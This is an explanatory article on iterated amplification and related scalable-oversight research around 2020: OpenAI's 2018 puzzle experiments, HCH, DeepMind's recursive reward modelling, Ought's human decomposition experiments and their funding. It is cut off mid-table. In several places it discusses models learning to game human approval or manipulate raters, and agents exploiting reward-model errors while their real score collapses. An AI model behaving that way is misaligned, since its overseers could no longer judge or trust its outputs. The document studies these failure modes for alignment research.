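# Iterated amplification around 2020: who continued the work, what they found, and why they kept or left it

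## What is iterated amplification, and what had been shown by 2019?

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither do nor judge without help. Its main developer was Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI laboratory OpenAI. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model in training answer those, and the person combines the results into a better answer than the model could have given alone. The model then learns to give that answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the slightly stronger model. The method belongs to the field of AI alignment, which tries to build AI systems that aim at what their users want. It appeals to researchers in the field because a person sets the standard for a good answer throughout, even once the model can do things the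 person can't.

OpenAI published the first experiments in October 2018. They used small mathematical puzzles, with a computer program in the person's place.

### Tasks without a training signal

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, such as a label, a reward or some other measure of how well it is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go. A person can demonstrate good driving or rate a system's driving, though no program can judge it. They called a third kind of task "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, because nobody can take in enough of the problem to demonstrate a good solution or recognise one. Waiting for results is possible in principle, but a transit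 system might take ten years to yield one data point.

In such cases, developers tend to pick something measurable that correlates with the real goal. Christiano and colleagues considered this dangerous as well as inaccurate. For example, users' reported satisfaction may track long-term benefit to society quite well until someone intensively trains a system to maximise it. The system may then learn to make things look better than they are, or to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

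Iterated amplification builds a training signal for a large task out of signals for smaller ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, bases the method on two assumptions about people. The first is that a person who can't do the whole task can still identify its parts. For example, someone asked to defend a collection of servers and routers could consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The second is that a person can do very small instances of the task unaided, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

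### Amplification and distillation

Christiano and colleagues wrote Amplify^H(X) for the system of a person, H, working with several copies of a model, X. In the amplification step, H receives a question Q, asks a first subquestion Q₁ and gets X's answer A₁. H then chooses a second subquestion, possibly in light of A₁, and continues for a fixed number of rounds, k, before giving a final answer A. Even if X is weak, H with several calls to X should do better than X alone.

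In the training step that follows, called distillation, X learns to produce the answer A directly from the question Q, without the subquestions. One full cycle replaces X with Distill(Amplify^H(X)). H is the same person throughout, and only the helpers improve.

Asking a real person to take part in every training example would cost far too much, so the 2018 implementation added a second model, H′, which learns to imitate H. Four processes run in parallel:

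1. The system samples questions, has the real H answer them with X's help, and records the whole transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A).
2. H′ trains on these transcripts, learning to predict which subquestions H asks and which final answer H gives.
3. The system samples many more questions and answers them with Amplify^H′(X), in which the imitator does H's job.
4. X trains by ordinary supervised learning on the resulting pairs of question and answer.

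H′ has a much easier task than X. It only has to learn how a person splits questions and combines answers, not how to solve whole problems, so it should need far less human data. H′ still has to keep training until the end, because X's answers change as X improves and H responds to them differently.

At the start X answers at random, so it can't help H. H can still answer some questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then rely on X for easy subquestions and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer next. The collaboration doesn't have to be efficient. Even if H and ten copies of X do 10% better than one copy alone, X can still improve by learning from their combined answers.

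H also never has to see the whole problem. Many real questions come with a large body of material, such as a hundred-page design document. H can delegate questions about parts of it, and then about parts of those parts, until each question concerns one isolated fact.

The finished X answers in one pass, and its internal procedure will generally not mirror the steps H took. Christiano and colleagues counted this as an advantage, since solving the pieces of a problem separately is often much less efficient than treating the problem as a whole. But it also means that nobody can check how X reached an answer by reading H's decomposition off the trained model.

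Distillation can also use reinforcement learning, with the amplified system scoring X's answers instead of providing answers for X to copy. The 2018 experiments used copying, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would need reinforcement learning. This would let X find answers that H and the helpers could recognise as good but not produce. It would also reward X for any bad answer they scored highly, so the scores would have the same problem as other proxies.

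### HCH, the tree that nobody builds

If distillation worked perfectly, X would answer every question exactly as the amplified system would. Then X = Amplify^H(X), meaning that X answers as a person would if they could consult X. Christiano had described such a machine in January 2016 and named it HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In his version, a man called Hugh has a machine that perfectly imitates Hugh with access to the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

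HCH is a tree of people. If each of them asks ten subquestions and the tree runs six levels below the first person, it contains 1,111,111 people, and every further level multiplies the number by about ten. Rohin Shah, who summarised the 2018 paper for the Alignment Newsletter, explained that a huge tree of people could in theory supply correct labels for arbitrarily difficult questions, but iterated amplification has a person split the question only once and uses the current X in place of the rest of the tree. If X already answers as well as a tree of depth d, then Amplify^H(X) answers as well as a tree of depth d + 1, and distillation trains X to match it.

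HCH therefore describes the goal of the training. A real X only predicts what people in the tree would say, and it can't be more capable than the learning algorithm that produced it. Christiano wrote in 2016 that he did not know whether such a system would even match the abilities of its underlying algorithm, or whether it would continue to reflect Hugh's judgement. He saw a tension between the two, because a more guarded Hugh makes the system more likely to serve his interests but less capable.

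### One puzzle worked by hand

The simplest of the 2018 tasks shows the whole mechanism. A permutation σ is a rule that shuffles a set of items, sending each item to one place and no two to the same place. The task is to find where an item x ends up after k applications of the rule, written σ^k(x), for k from 2 to 63. H can directly look up only a single step, σ(x). Christiano and colleagues called such look-ups primitive questions, and H always gets the correct answer to them immediately.

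H splits the problem by halving the exponent:

- for even powers, σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x));
- for odd powers, σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x))).

Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, σ^13(x) = σ(σ^6(σ^6(x))). Suppose a permutation sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7, and 7 back to 1. To find σ^13(1), H asks X for σ^6(1), and a competent X returns 3. H then asks X for σ^6(3) and gets 5. Finally, H looks up σ(5) and answers 2. Counting directly confirms this, because thirteen steps around a loop of five end at the same place as three steps, and three steps from 1 lead through 3 and 5 to 2.

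Early in training this fails, because X cannot yet compute σ^6(1). But H can work out squares and cubes without X, using three look-ups for σ^3(1), for example. The training data therefore contain correct answers for those powers from the beginning, and X learns them first. H can then use X to find σ^6(1) = σ^3(σ^3(1)). X supplies σ^3(1) = 2 and σ^3(2) = 3, so H reports 3. In this way X learns the powers from 4 to 7, then those from 8 to 15 (including 13), then 16 to 31, and finally 32 to 63.

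With X, H needs two subquestions and at most one look-up per question, however large the exponent. The same recursion without X would need 13 look-ups for σ^13 and 63 for σ^63, and the work would double with every level.

Mistakes can build up as the questions get harder. An answer for σ^13 needs two correct answers for σ^6. If X gets those right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the amplified system gets about 90% of the harder questions right, and X, which imitates that system, does slightly worse still. Christiano and colleagues saw this pattern when they plotted accuracy at each depth. The amplified system at one depth scored slightly below X at the previous depth, but the gap was small enough for training to keep progressing. To stabilize training, they had H′ consult a running average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one.

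### The 2018 results

Each of the other four tasks also consists of a set of facts too large to take in at a glance, questions about them, and a rule for splitting the questions. A short program, rather than a person, applied the rule. The last column gives the total number of queries to that program during training.

| Task | What X has to answer | How the program splits the question | Queries |
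|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item land after k steps? | Two questions with half the exponent, plus one step if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined through earlier variables? | Look up the definition, evaluate the two variables in it, look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all bit strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
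| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is y from x in a network of one-way links? | Find the first point on the route and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

Shortest path differs from the other tasks because part of its decomposition doesn't make the question any smaller. To find the first point on the route, the program gives X the same question. It then gets a second candidate, either by querying X again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and uses X's distance estimates to keep the better of the two. X's answers improve through repeated comparison.

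Christiano and colleagues compared this with a model that trained on the correct answers directly. They aimed only to match that model, using less information. X learned all five tasks, needing at worst modestly more training steps. It used about twice as much computation per question. Producing one answer took between 3 and 10 calls each to X and H′, and X trained on each answer about ten times, so generating the data took roughly as much computation as learning from it. A second machine generated the data in parallel, so the elapsed time was the same.

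The two methods differed much more in how much outside help they needed. Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correctly labelled examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the splitting program. Experts could answer that many queries by hand, though it would be expensive, but they could not realistically label tens of millions of examples.

That ratio makes the method look better than it should, though, because H′ was imitating a rule that fits on a few lines and so learned quickly. A person splitting up a question about transport policy has no such simple rule, and Christiano and colleagues expected that imitating a person might take a high-quality language model and far more data. They still thought the general point would hold, since splitting a task with X's help is never harder than solving it without that help.

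They also acknowledged other simplifications. Their tasks had known solutions, which made the results easy to score but left out the cases that motivate the method. X learned by copying, not from a reward. The training questions already covered every subquestion that would come up, whereas a designer working on a real problem would have to construct such a set. The largest simplification was that no person took part. They said the experiments did not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do so. OpenAI said at the time that it planned to involve people later.

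Christiano and colleagues supported this central assumption with an argument but no data. They argued that human organisations often outperform individuals, and that copies of X should be easier to coordinate than employees. The copies can work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel, and they have no office politics or conflicting preferences. In the transit example, H could ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks, break each of those down further, and then weigh the answers, which requires value judgements as well as facts. The argument is sensible, but members of a good organisation also share years of background that no one writes into a subquestion. Ought, a research non-profit, was already running experiments with people on factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard thinking can be done in small, separate pieces.

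### Expert iteration without a scoreboard

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber had already published a very similar training loop, expert iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). DeepMind used the same idea in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, its programs for Go, chess and shogi. Christiano compared AlphaGo Zero to iterated amplification in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). AlphaGo Zero has a network that suggests moves and another function that estimates who will win. Before each move, it runs 1,600 steps of tree search guided by both, which finds a better move than the network would have suggested alone. This search is the amplification step. The network then trains to predict the outcome of the search, which is the distillation step.

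However, Go provides an external objective, which iterated amplification lacks. The rules of Go determine who won, even when both players move at random. In iterated amplification, the only standard for a good answer about transit policy is the one implicit in how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies. When a reader raised this point under Christiano's essay, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the experiments.

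The 2018 results are fairly good evidence on a narrower question than the one about people. They show that a model can learn from a target that depends on its own changing answers, with no score to correct it, and still arrive at the right solutions. The conditions were favourable, since primitive questions always returned the truth and the program in H's role always split questions correctly, so neither introduced errors. Using a person who sometimes splits questions badly would be a much harder test of stability.

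### The hopes of 2018

Shah recommended the paper as the clearest case for the method as a source of training signals, but warned that it left out much of Christiano's thinking. The omitted part concerned safety. *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018), a series of essays that Christiano started a week after OpenAI's announcement, makes the larger argument by induction. It starts from a person whose aims are good by definition, since they are the aims the system should serve. If a team of aligned agents is smarter than any one of its members and remains aligned as a team, it can oversee the training of a successor slightly smarter than each of them. If an overseer that is smarter than its trainee can pass on its aims along with its skills, the successor is aligned too and can join the next team. The best agents at each point in training would then be fit to supervise the next.

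The five puzzles didn't test any link in that chain, because a program that finds shortest paths has no aims to preserve. In his preface, Christiano called iterated amplification "a research program rather than a worked out solution", but he also described it as the most concrete framework then available for aligning powerful machine learning with human interests. In 2017 he had given a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train benign agents as capable as the best of their kind. He explained in 2018 that the structure helped him because it split one problem into two, amplification and distillation, that each looked easier, though he expected at least one of them to contain almost all of the difficulty.

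## Who was continuing the work around 2020, and what did each group take from it?

Only a few small groups worked on iterated amplification around 2020, and most of them took up one part of it. At OpenAI, Christiano led a team of seven called Reflection, whose work he described in a job advertisement, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*. He thought GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, was similar enough to future systems that the team could study alignment on it directly instead of relying on analogies. The team put 60% of its effort into tasks too hard for people to judge. It was training models to summarise more text than its human trainers had time to read, and weaker models that handled short passages helped oversee stronger ones that handled long texts. Another 20% went into applying simpler alignment methods to OpenAI's commercial service. The rest went into conceptual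 research and into debate, a method that trains two copies of a model to argue for rival answers before a judge who knows less than they do, although people still played the debaters in the team's experiments.

Ought tested factored cognition with human participants. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, came from a Stanford laboratory that studies computation and cognition. Participants first tried to answer questions by breaking them into small pieces, and later tried to judge answers the same way, which is called factored evaluation. In 2020 Ought ended those experiments and turned to software for forecasting and research that used GPT-3 for part of the work.

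Work elsewhere was mostly theory and explanation. Jan Leike and his colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had proposed recursive reward modelling, in which a person helped by models judges results instead of writing answers for a model to copy. Evan Hubinger, at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, asked which version of amplification would be safe if the training worked perfectly. Chi Nguyen, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained Christiano's research agenda in a document to which Christiano added comments. Rafael Harth wrote a guide to amplification and debate. Such guides were needed, as one of the DeepMind researchers had admitted in 2018 to not being entirely sure how their own proposal related to Christiano's.

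| Group | Main work, 2019 to early 2021 | Assumption it tested or borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | Experiments with people, then research software | Tested whether people can divide hard thinking into small, separate pieces |
| OpenAI's Reflection team | Summaries of long texts, training on human feedback, debates between people | Tested whether weaker models can help people oversee stronger ones |
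| DeepMind's reward modelling group | Recursive reward modelling | Borrowed the assisted overseer, and added the assumption that judging is easier than doing |
| Hubinger at MIRI | Comparison of training schemes | Examined whether HCH, the unlimited tree of people, is a safe thing to copy |
| Nguyen and Harth | Explanations for other researchers | Examined how the steps of the argument fit together |

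Most of these projects shared a weak point, their reliance on factored cognition. In his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, Shah explained that debate, like amplification, tries to approximate the answer of a huge tree of people. Factored cognition implies that such a tree can do any task that matters. Shah called this controversial, because many researchers believed that thinking needs a large context and flashes of intuition that a tree of people with little time could not reproduce. Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, the main developer of debate, thought the two methods were so nearly equivalent that probably either both would work or neither would. One negative result about decomposition could therefore count against most of the projects, even though different groups ran them.

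### People and money

People also moved between the groups. Beth Barnes was a research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist, Shane Legg, before she joined OpenAI. She was working on debate there when Filan (2021) interviewed her for the podcast AXRP. William Saunders, who worked on Ought's experiments, later moved to OpenAI. Leike left DeepMind in June 2020 and went on to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Christiano had left OpenAI for the new Alignment Research Center by the time he spoke to Filan (2021).

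Ought's money came largely from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds much AI safety research. Its first grant to Ought, in May 2018, was $525,000. In *Ought — General Support (2018)*, Open Philanthropy's reasons included the neglect of this line of research, Stuhlmüller's flexibility, and Christiano's enthusiasm for the plan, adding that "we trust his judgement". Christiano was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and was also making his own grant to Ought.

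Open Philanthropy gave Ought another $1,000,000 in November 2019 and $1,593,333 in January 2020, according to its *Ought — General Support (2020)*. Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists the January grant as $1,333,333 in its own *Ought — General Support (2020)*. The $260,000 difference equals the amount that Ought (2020) credited to a partnership with the organisation Effective Giving and the donor Ben Delo. In February 2020, Ought announced $3.8 million in donations. Open Philanthropy's two grants made up more than two thirds of that, and Christiano gave $900,000, nearly a quarter.

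So the main developer of amplification advised the largest funder of its main experimental test and was himself the second-largest donor. A committee set the size of the 2020 grant, but Open Philanthropy said it saw the pros and cons much as before. The grants show that people close to the idea wanted it tested, but they are weak evidence that anyone more distant had examined it and found it promising.

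A lack of money did not limit Ought's work in 2020. It had planned to spend about $2.5 million that year but spent about $1.2 million, because it hired more slowly than expected and stopped its experiments with human participants. It ended the year with about $3.1 million and was not asking the public for donations. MIRI, by comparison, spent $7.5 million that year.

### Copying the overseer or seeking its approval

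By 2020 researchers had names for the two kinds of distillation, copying the overseer's answers and learning from its scores. The overseer is again a person, H, working with copies of the model, X:

- **Imitative amplification** is the copying used for the 2018 puzzles. X learns to make its answer to a question Q as close as possible to the overseer's.
- **Approval-based amplification** has X answer first. The overseer then answers a different question, "How good is this answer to Q?", and X learns to give answers that score highly.

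Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) combined imitation with regular inspection, in which the amplified overseer examines the model as it changes during training. OpenAI's Reflection team had mostly trained GPT-3 on a reward learned from human feedback, which is closer to approval than to imitation. Ought had also moved towards approval.

Suppose a city asks X which bus route to cut. If X is trained by imitation, it learns to recommend what H and the helpers would. If it is trained on approval, it can propose a cut they wouldn't have thought of, but it can also learn which phrases make a bad recommendation look good to H.

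Hubinger argued in 2020 that this made imitation the safer choice. He called a training objective "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that scored perfectly on it would at least be trying to do what people want. No real model scores perfectly, but Hubinger thought an objective with this property was less exposed to the problems that usually arise when a proxy is heavily optimised.

For imitation, the optimum is HCH, provided the training questions keep expanding as the model improves. HCH consists of people, so researchers can at least reason about what it would do. The optimum for approval is much less familiar. Hubinger described it as a tree of people with models between them, each trained to maximise approval from the part of the tree that judges it. This differs from a model that gives whichever answer HCH would approve of most, because the helpers have also learned to maximise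 approval. If the models can game human approval, he saw no reason to call the tree safe.

As a fix, Hubinger considered having H write an answer first, then look at X's answer and rate how similar the two are, which would turn approval back into imitation. He doubted that this would work, because H would still read X's answer before rating it, and that could change how H thinks about the rating.

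Other researchers questioned whether HCH deserved the trust Hubinger placed in it. Hubinger said there was a strong case that a group of people would be aligned if their instructions forbade dangerous steps, such as running arbitrary computer programs by hand. One critic replied that human society is also a group of people and often does things that no single intelligent person would choose. Another suspected that HCH could not do complex tasks under such restrictions. Hubinger answered that this would make HCH less capable, not less aligned. But then anyone could make HCH aligned by telling its members to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so calling it aligned means little without saying how capable it must be. Hubinger accepted this and narrowed his claim, saying that an HCH of real people with careful instructions was more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned.

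Saunders thought imitation-based and approval-based training were less distinct than Hubinger suggested. Some problems may be solvable only by generating many candidates and picking the one that looks best. If the people in HCH solve them that way, they are searching for approval inside the tree, which brings back the danger of approval-based training. Designers can also restrict approval-based methods, for example by limiting a debater to direct quotations from a text that a person wrote. Saunders still expected imitation to be safer by default wherever people could solve a problem without such a search, and he wanted to use approval only where imitation failed.

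Christiano worried about imitation mainly in cases where the overseer had become more capable than the model. The participants had discussed this by email in September 2019. Because X has a limited size, H with enough helpers may give answers that X cannot reproduce however long it trains. X can then give only its closest approximation, which may not be good. For example, a small model imitating an expert's proofs might match the vocabulary and layout but get the logic wrong, when a simpler proof would have been more useful. Imitation would then need a sophisticated measure of closeness, whereas an overseer that scores answers can rank the ones X is able to give.

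One participant suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers for X, as a teacher does for a child. The overseer could raise the difficulty gradually and back off, or try another approach, when X stopped learning. Nobody had replied to this suggestion by the time the participant described the emails publicly.

Hubinger's argument and Christiano's objection could both be right, because the argument is about the limit of perfect imitation and the objection is about a model that can't reach it. The objection matters more for anyone planning to train a real model, since real models are limited in capability from the start. On competitiveness more generally, Hubinger argued that imitative amplification is a language-modelling task, so it should benefit from any progress in language models. Saunders, on the other side, hadn't yet written out his promised argument for why approval would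 be safe. He did give a practical reason for using it, which was that it made experiments with people easier to run, partly because imitation needed such large question trees.

### Recursive reward modelling, step by step

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) started from a method that already worked in games. A person gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, and a separate reward model learns to predict that feedback. The agent trains by reinforcement learning to earn high predicted rewards.

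Recursive reward modelling (RRM) extends this to results that people cannot judge unaided:

1. Developers train an agent, A₁, with ordinary reward modelling on a task that the person can judge.
2. They start training A₂ on a broader task. The person judges A₂'s results with help from A₁, which might summarise data, supply background or solve a small part of the problem.
3. A reward model learns from these assisted judgements, and A₂ trains on its predictions.
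4. A₂ helps the person judge A₃, and the process repeats.

Their main example was an agent that writes fantasy novels. To reward it, the person would have to read every novel in full. Helpers could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, and each is simpler than writing the novel. Developers can therefore train the helpers first, also by reward modelling.

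The scheme depends on tasks being easier to judge than to do. Leike and colleagues gave yes-or-no questions as an exception, since checking a one-word answer can be as hard as finding it. Requiring the agent to explain its answer restores the advantage, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce.

They also compared the scheme to statements in logic. In ordinary reward modelling, the agent proposes x and the person applies a test φ, which resembles ∃x φ(x), "there is an x that passes the test φ". With one helper the statement can take the form ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), "there is an x that passes the test against every y". For instance, A₂ might propose a design for a secure network, x, and A₁ might propose an attack on it, y. The person only has to judge whether the design withstands that attack. Each further level of helpers adds another "there is" or "for every", and mathematicians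 can write nearly any statement they care about with finitely many of these. The comparison suggests that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks, but it assumes that A₁ finds a successful attack whenever one exists, which training can't guarantee.

Leike and colleagues listed several ways the process might fail. If the person and helpers forget to assess some aspect of the work, the new agent may change that aspect in any way. They suggested having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the division omits. They did not know whether small errors by A₁ would grow into larger errors in A₂. If developers could keep those errors bounded, they could argue for safety by induction, as Christiano did.

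They thought the greatest weakness might be that an agent learns to exploit mistakes in its reward model. They reprinted Atari results in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's predicted reward rose while its real score collapsed. Continued human feedback can correct such mistakes, and agents had learned successfully from reward models in several games and simulated movement tasks. Researchers can detect the failure in a game by checking the real score, but a fantasy novel has no such score, so correction would depend on the person and the helpers noticing the mistake.

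### Was it a form of amplification?

Leike and colleagues wrote that RRM "can be thought of as an instance of *iterated amplification*", with reward modelling in place of imitation. When they developed RRM, though, they took amplification to mean something quite different. After consulting Christiano and Stuhlmüller, they called that other idea "imitating expert reasoning".

Leike and colleagues illustrated expert reasoning with the question "How many pineapples are there in Denmark?" An expert would ask for Denmark's population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage, then combine the answers. A model could learn to ask and answer the same subquestions. They expected this approach to make agents easier to understand and trust, but thought it might not perform as well as RRM. RRM only requires a person to judge the outcome, though they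 can also comment on the agent's reasoning.

Christiano defined iterated amplification more broadly, as any scheme that combines a procedure for making an agent more capable with a procedure for training an efficient agent from a stronger expert. He thought RRM fitted this definition and had been developed mostly independently. One reader pointed out that Christiano had already proposed applying reward modelling recursively. The reader was glad that DeepMind would put resources into the idea, but disappointed that the lab had not produced a separate approach that might succeed if Christiano's failed.

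### Judging in advance or in hindsight

Christiano counted RRM as amplification but saw an important difference in when the overseer makes its judgement. He explained this in 2021, when a reader asked whether anyone was still pursuing iterated amplification. In RRM, people judge what happened after an agent acted, so the agent may use intuitions or abilities that people don't understand and take actions that nobody could have recognised as good beforehand.

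Leike and colleagues illustrated the attraction of RRM with move 37 from one of the Go games played by DeepMind's program AlphaGo. No human would have recommended the move, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. An overseer judging each move in advance might well have rejected it, while one who waited for the result would have rewarded it. By rewarding results, RRM can let a model learn good actions even when its overseer doesn't see why they are good.

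This approach makes the safety problem harder. A stronger agent acts on plans that its overseers can't follow, and a group of weaker agents has to keep it under control. If they fail, the consequences could be catastrophic, and judging the result afterwards would be too late. Christiano expected that in practice developers would also review plans in advance and block any that looked dangerous. Serious trouble would then require an agent that could overpower slightly weaker agents with a plan that had looked harmless.

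Christiano thought it quite plausible that RRM would break down only long after AI had transformed the world, in which case it might be good enough for the period that mattered. He said most researchers cared more about whether a method worked in practice than about whether it could ever fail. In his own research, he preferred not to depend on luck and looked for any case in which a method would go badly wrong.

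## Can people answer or judge hard questions when each sees only a small piece?

Ought ran experiments from 2018 to the end of 2019 in which people played every role that a model would play in iterated amplification. The experiments did not settle the question. Participants did better than guessing in some tests, but they worked slowly and often disagreed, and the trees of questions grew too large for them to finish. Ought began with what it called factored generation, in which participants split up a question to produce an answer, and later moved to factored evaluation.

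### Answering in pieces

Ought (2018) reported in July that it had run only informal sessions with one user at a time. Group sessions began towards the end of the year in a web app called Mosaic. Each participant saw one "workspace" at a time, containing a single question, and could answer it or pass parts of it on as new questions. Ought had expected a human manager to assign the work, but this was too difficult, so a developer wrote a program to do it.

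Ought (2018) described the first seven sessions in its December update. Each lasted an hour and had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In all but one, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, generally with 90 seconds per workspace. A person working alone needs 5 to 10 minutes for such a question. Answering one in pieces took at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted.

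Some of the delay came from the rules. The 90-second limit forced people to divide the work, but it also made them rush. Ought became more optimistic about limiting the text that could enter or leave a workspace, for example to 400 characters. It also introduced "oracles", participants with unlimited time and the full background. They directly answered subquestions that people could obviously have split up successfully, which left everyone else the ones where success was in doubt.

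Ought called these sessions exploratory and was reluctant to draw conclusions from them, but tentatively described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the same people could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but suspected that the sessions hadn't yet reached the hardest part of the problem.

### Programming in relay

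Ought also tried a looser arrangement in which people worked one after another. The experiment ran from September to November 2018, and Goldhaber and Evans wrote it up in July 2020 in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require mathematical insight and working code. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes to add to a shared page of notes and a shared program before a new player took over.

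Every player could see the whole problem, but ten minutes might be barely enough to read a hard one. Players could then contribute only if an earlier player had set out a small, self-contained task for them.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total, and solved four. This is not clearly a failure, because they spent an average of only 72 minutes on each problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Many problems therefore received no more time than a single person might have used, and some players could not have solved them alone anyway. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players was probably less efficient.

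The work on individual problems is more informative. One player recalled a puzzle about prime numbers for which the notes gave a clear next step, which was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime. The player could do that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. On other problems, the same player opened ten pages of notes and spent the whole turn reading them.

The longest chain had 41 players. They made substantial progress, but one line of the program still had an error when the last player finished. The program had grown so large and complex that players struggled to find the mistake in ten minutes. This result is more worrying for factored cognition than the number of solved problems, because splitting up work only helps if someone who sees a small part can notice what is wrong with it. When Goldhaber was asked later what the experiment had shown about the larger question,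 he said he didn't think there was much to conclude.

### From answering to judging

Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation in March 2019. Its most practical reason was that any interesting task had turned out to require an enormous tree of subquestions. Oracles could stand in for whole branches, but someone then had to choose which branches the other participants would work through. The toughest test would give that choice to an adversary, who would win by finding a place where splitting the question failed. Ought realised that such a test was already close to a contest over whether an answer was right.

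There were three other reasons:

- If an expert or a machine-learning system can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce that ability through decomposition. People only need a way to check the answers.
- Checking is often easier than solving, as with a finished Sudoku.
- A model that can't copy a demonstration exactly has to learn which imperfect answers are better than others. Factored evaluation provides that ranking, whereas factored generation provides only the example.

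The last reason matches Christiano's worry about imitation. Ought still expected deployed systems to combine generation and evaluation.

### The album-review game

The new experiments were set up as a game. The opening question was what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, far too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it each offered an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a plausible but wrong answer. Neither could lie about a quote or its position in the review. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing an answer.

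Each question started a new round with a different judge. Suppose the honest expert says the reviewer liked the songs but not the production, and the malicious expert says the reviewer found the whole album dull. The judge might ask whether the reviewer praises any particular song. Both experts reply, and a second judge decides which reply is honest, asking more questions if necessary. A branch of questions ends when a judge chooses without asking anything, perhaps because one expert has quoted a sentence that settles the matter.

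The method could work only if the honest expert won consistently, even against a very strong opponent. Ought wrote in 2019 that it had not yet shown this for reading comprehension.

The trees again became too large. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months without answering the opening question. Even 42 subquestions is a small number, since a tree in which every judge used all six questions would contain 42 after two levels and 258 after three. Ought's remedy was a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agreed to explore a single path through the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else.

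Ought had hoped that players would discover good ways of questioning the experts as they tried to win. Players found some, but many were tricks that suited only these rules or Pitchfork reviews. Participants and staff also designed strategies deliberately. In one, the judge asked both experts how likely each answer was to be better and which parts of it might mislead. Christiano and Saunders suggested always asking the experts how to choose between the answers, then following that procedure. But the malicious expert would also recommend a procedure, so someone would first have to judge between the two recommendations. Ought thought several of the strategies were promising but none was sufficient on its own.

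Careless mistakes were another problem, since a single misreading could let the malicious expert win. Ought began to consider giving the same piece of work to several people and letting them vote. It also decided that its own staff should develop the strategies and test them on very small trees first. Ten academics joined a board to review its experimental methods.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

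The last major experiment replaced live questioning with arguments that experts had written in advance. Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), a report by Saunders and five others, used reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. It worked as follows:

1. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to consider the claim at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false.
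2. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by writing subclaims and choosing quotes to support each one.
3. A second expert chose quotes from the review to undermine the argument.
4. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some judged whether the quotes supported a subclaim. Others judged whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim.

Ought called each of these arguments a claim tree and prepared three versions of it. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it. At depth 2, they also saw the layer of subclaims.

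The system accepted a claim only if the judges accepted every step in its tree. Ought combined several judgements of a step by taking a chosen percentile of them and comparing it with a threshold. For example, if four judges gave a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%, and the step would fail at a threshold of 50%.

Ought built trees for 51 reviews and restricted its main analysis to the 49 with at least four judgements for every step. Experts considered the claim true for 24 of those reviews and false for 25. Participants made 2,722 judgements, 1,552 of them at depth 2, where the average tree had 4.2 steps.

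Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, because accepting a false claim seemed the worse mistake. Recall is the share of true claims that the system accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims that it classified correctly. After seeing the data, Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth that gave the highest recall with precision above 0.80. The first three rows below show these fitted results, which cover all 51 trees at depths 0 and 1. The other rows show depth 2 results with different settings.

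| Version | Percentile used | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
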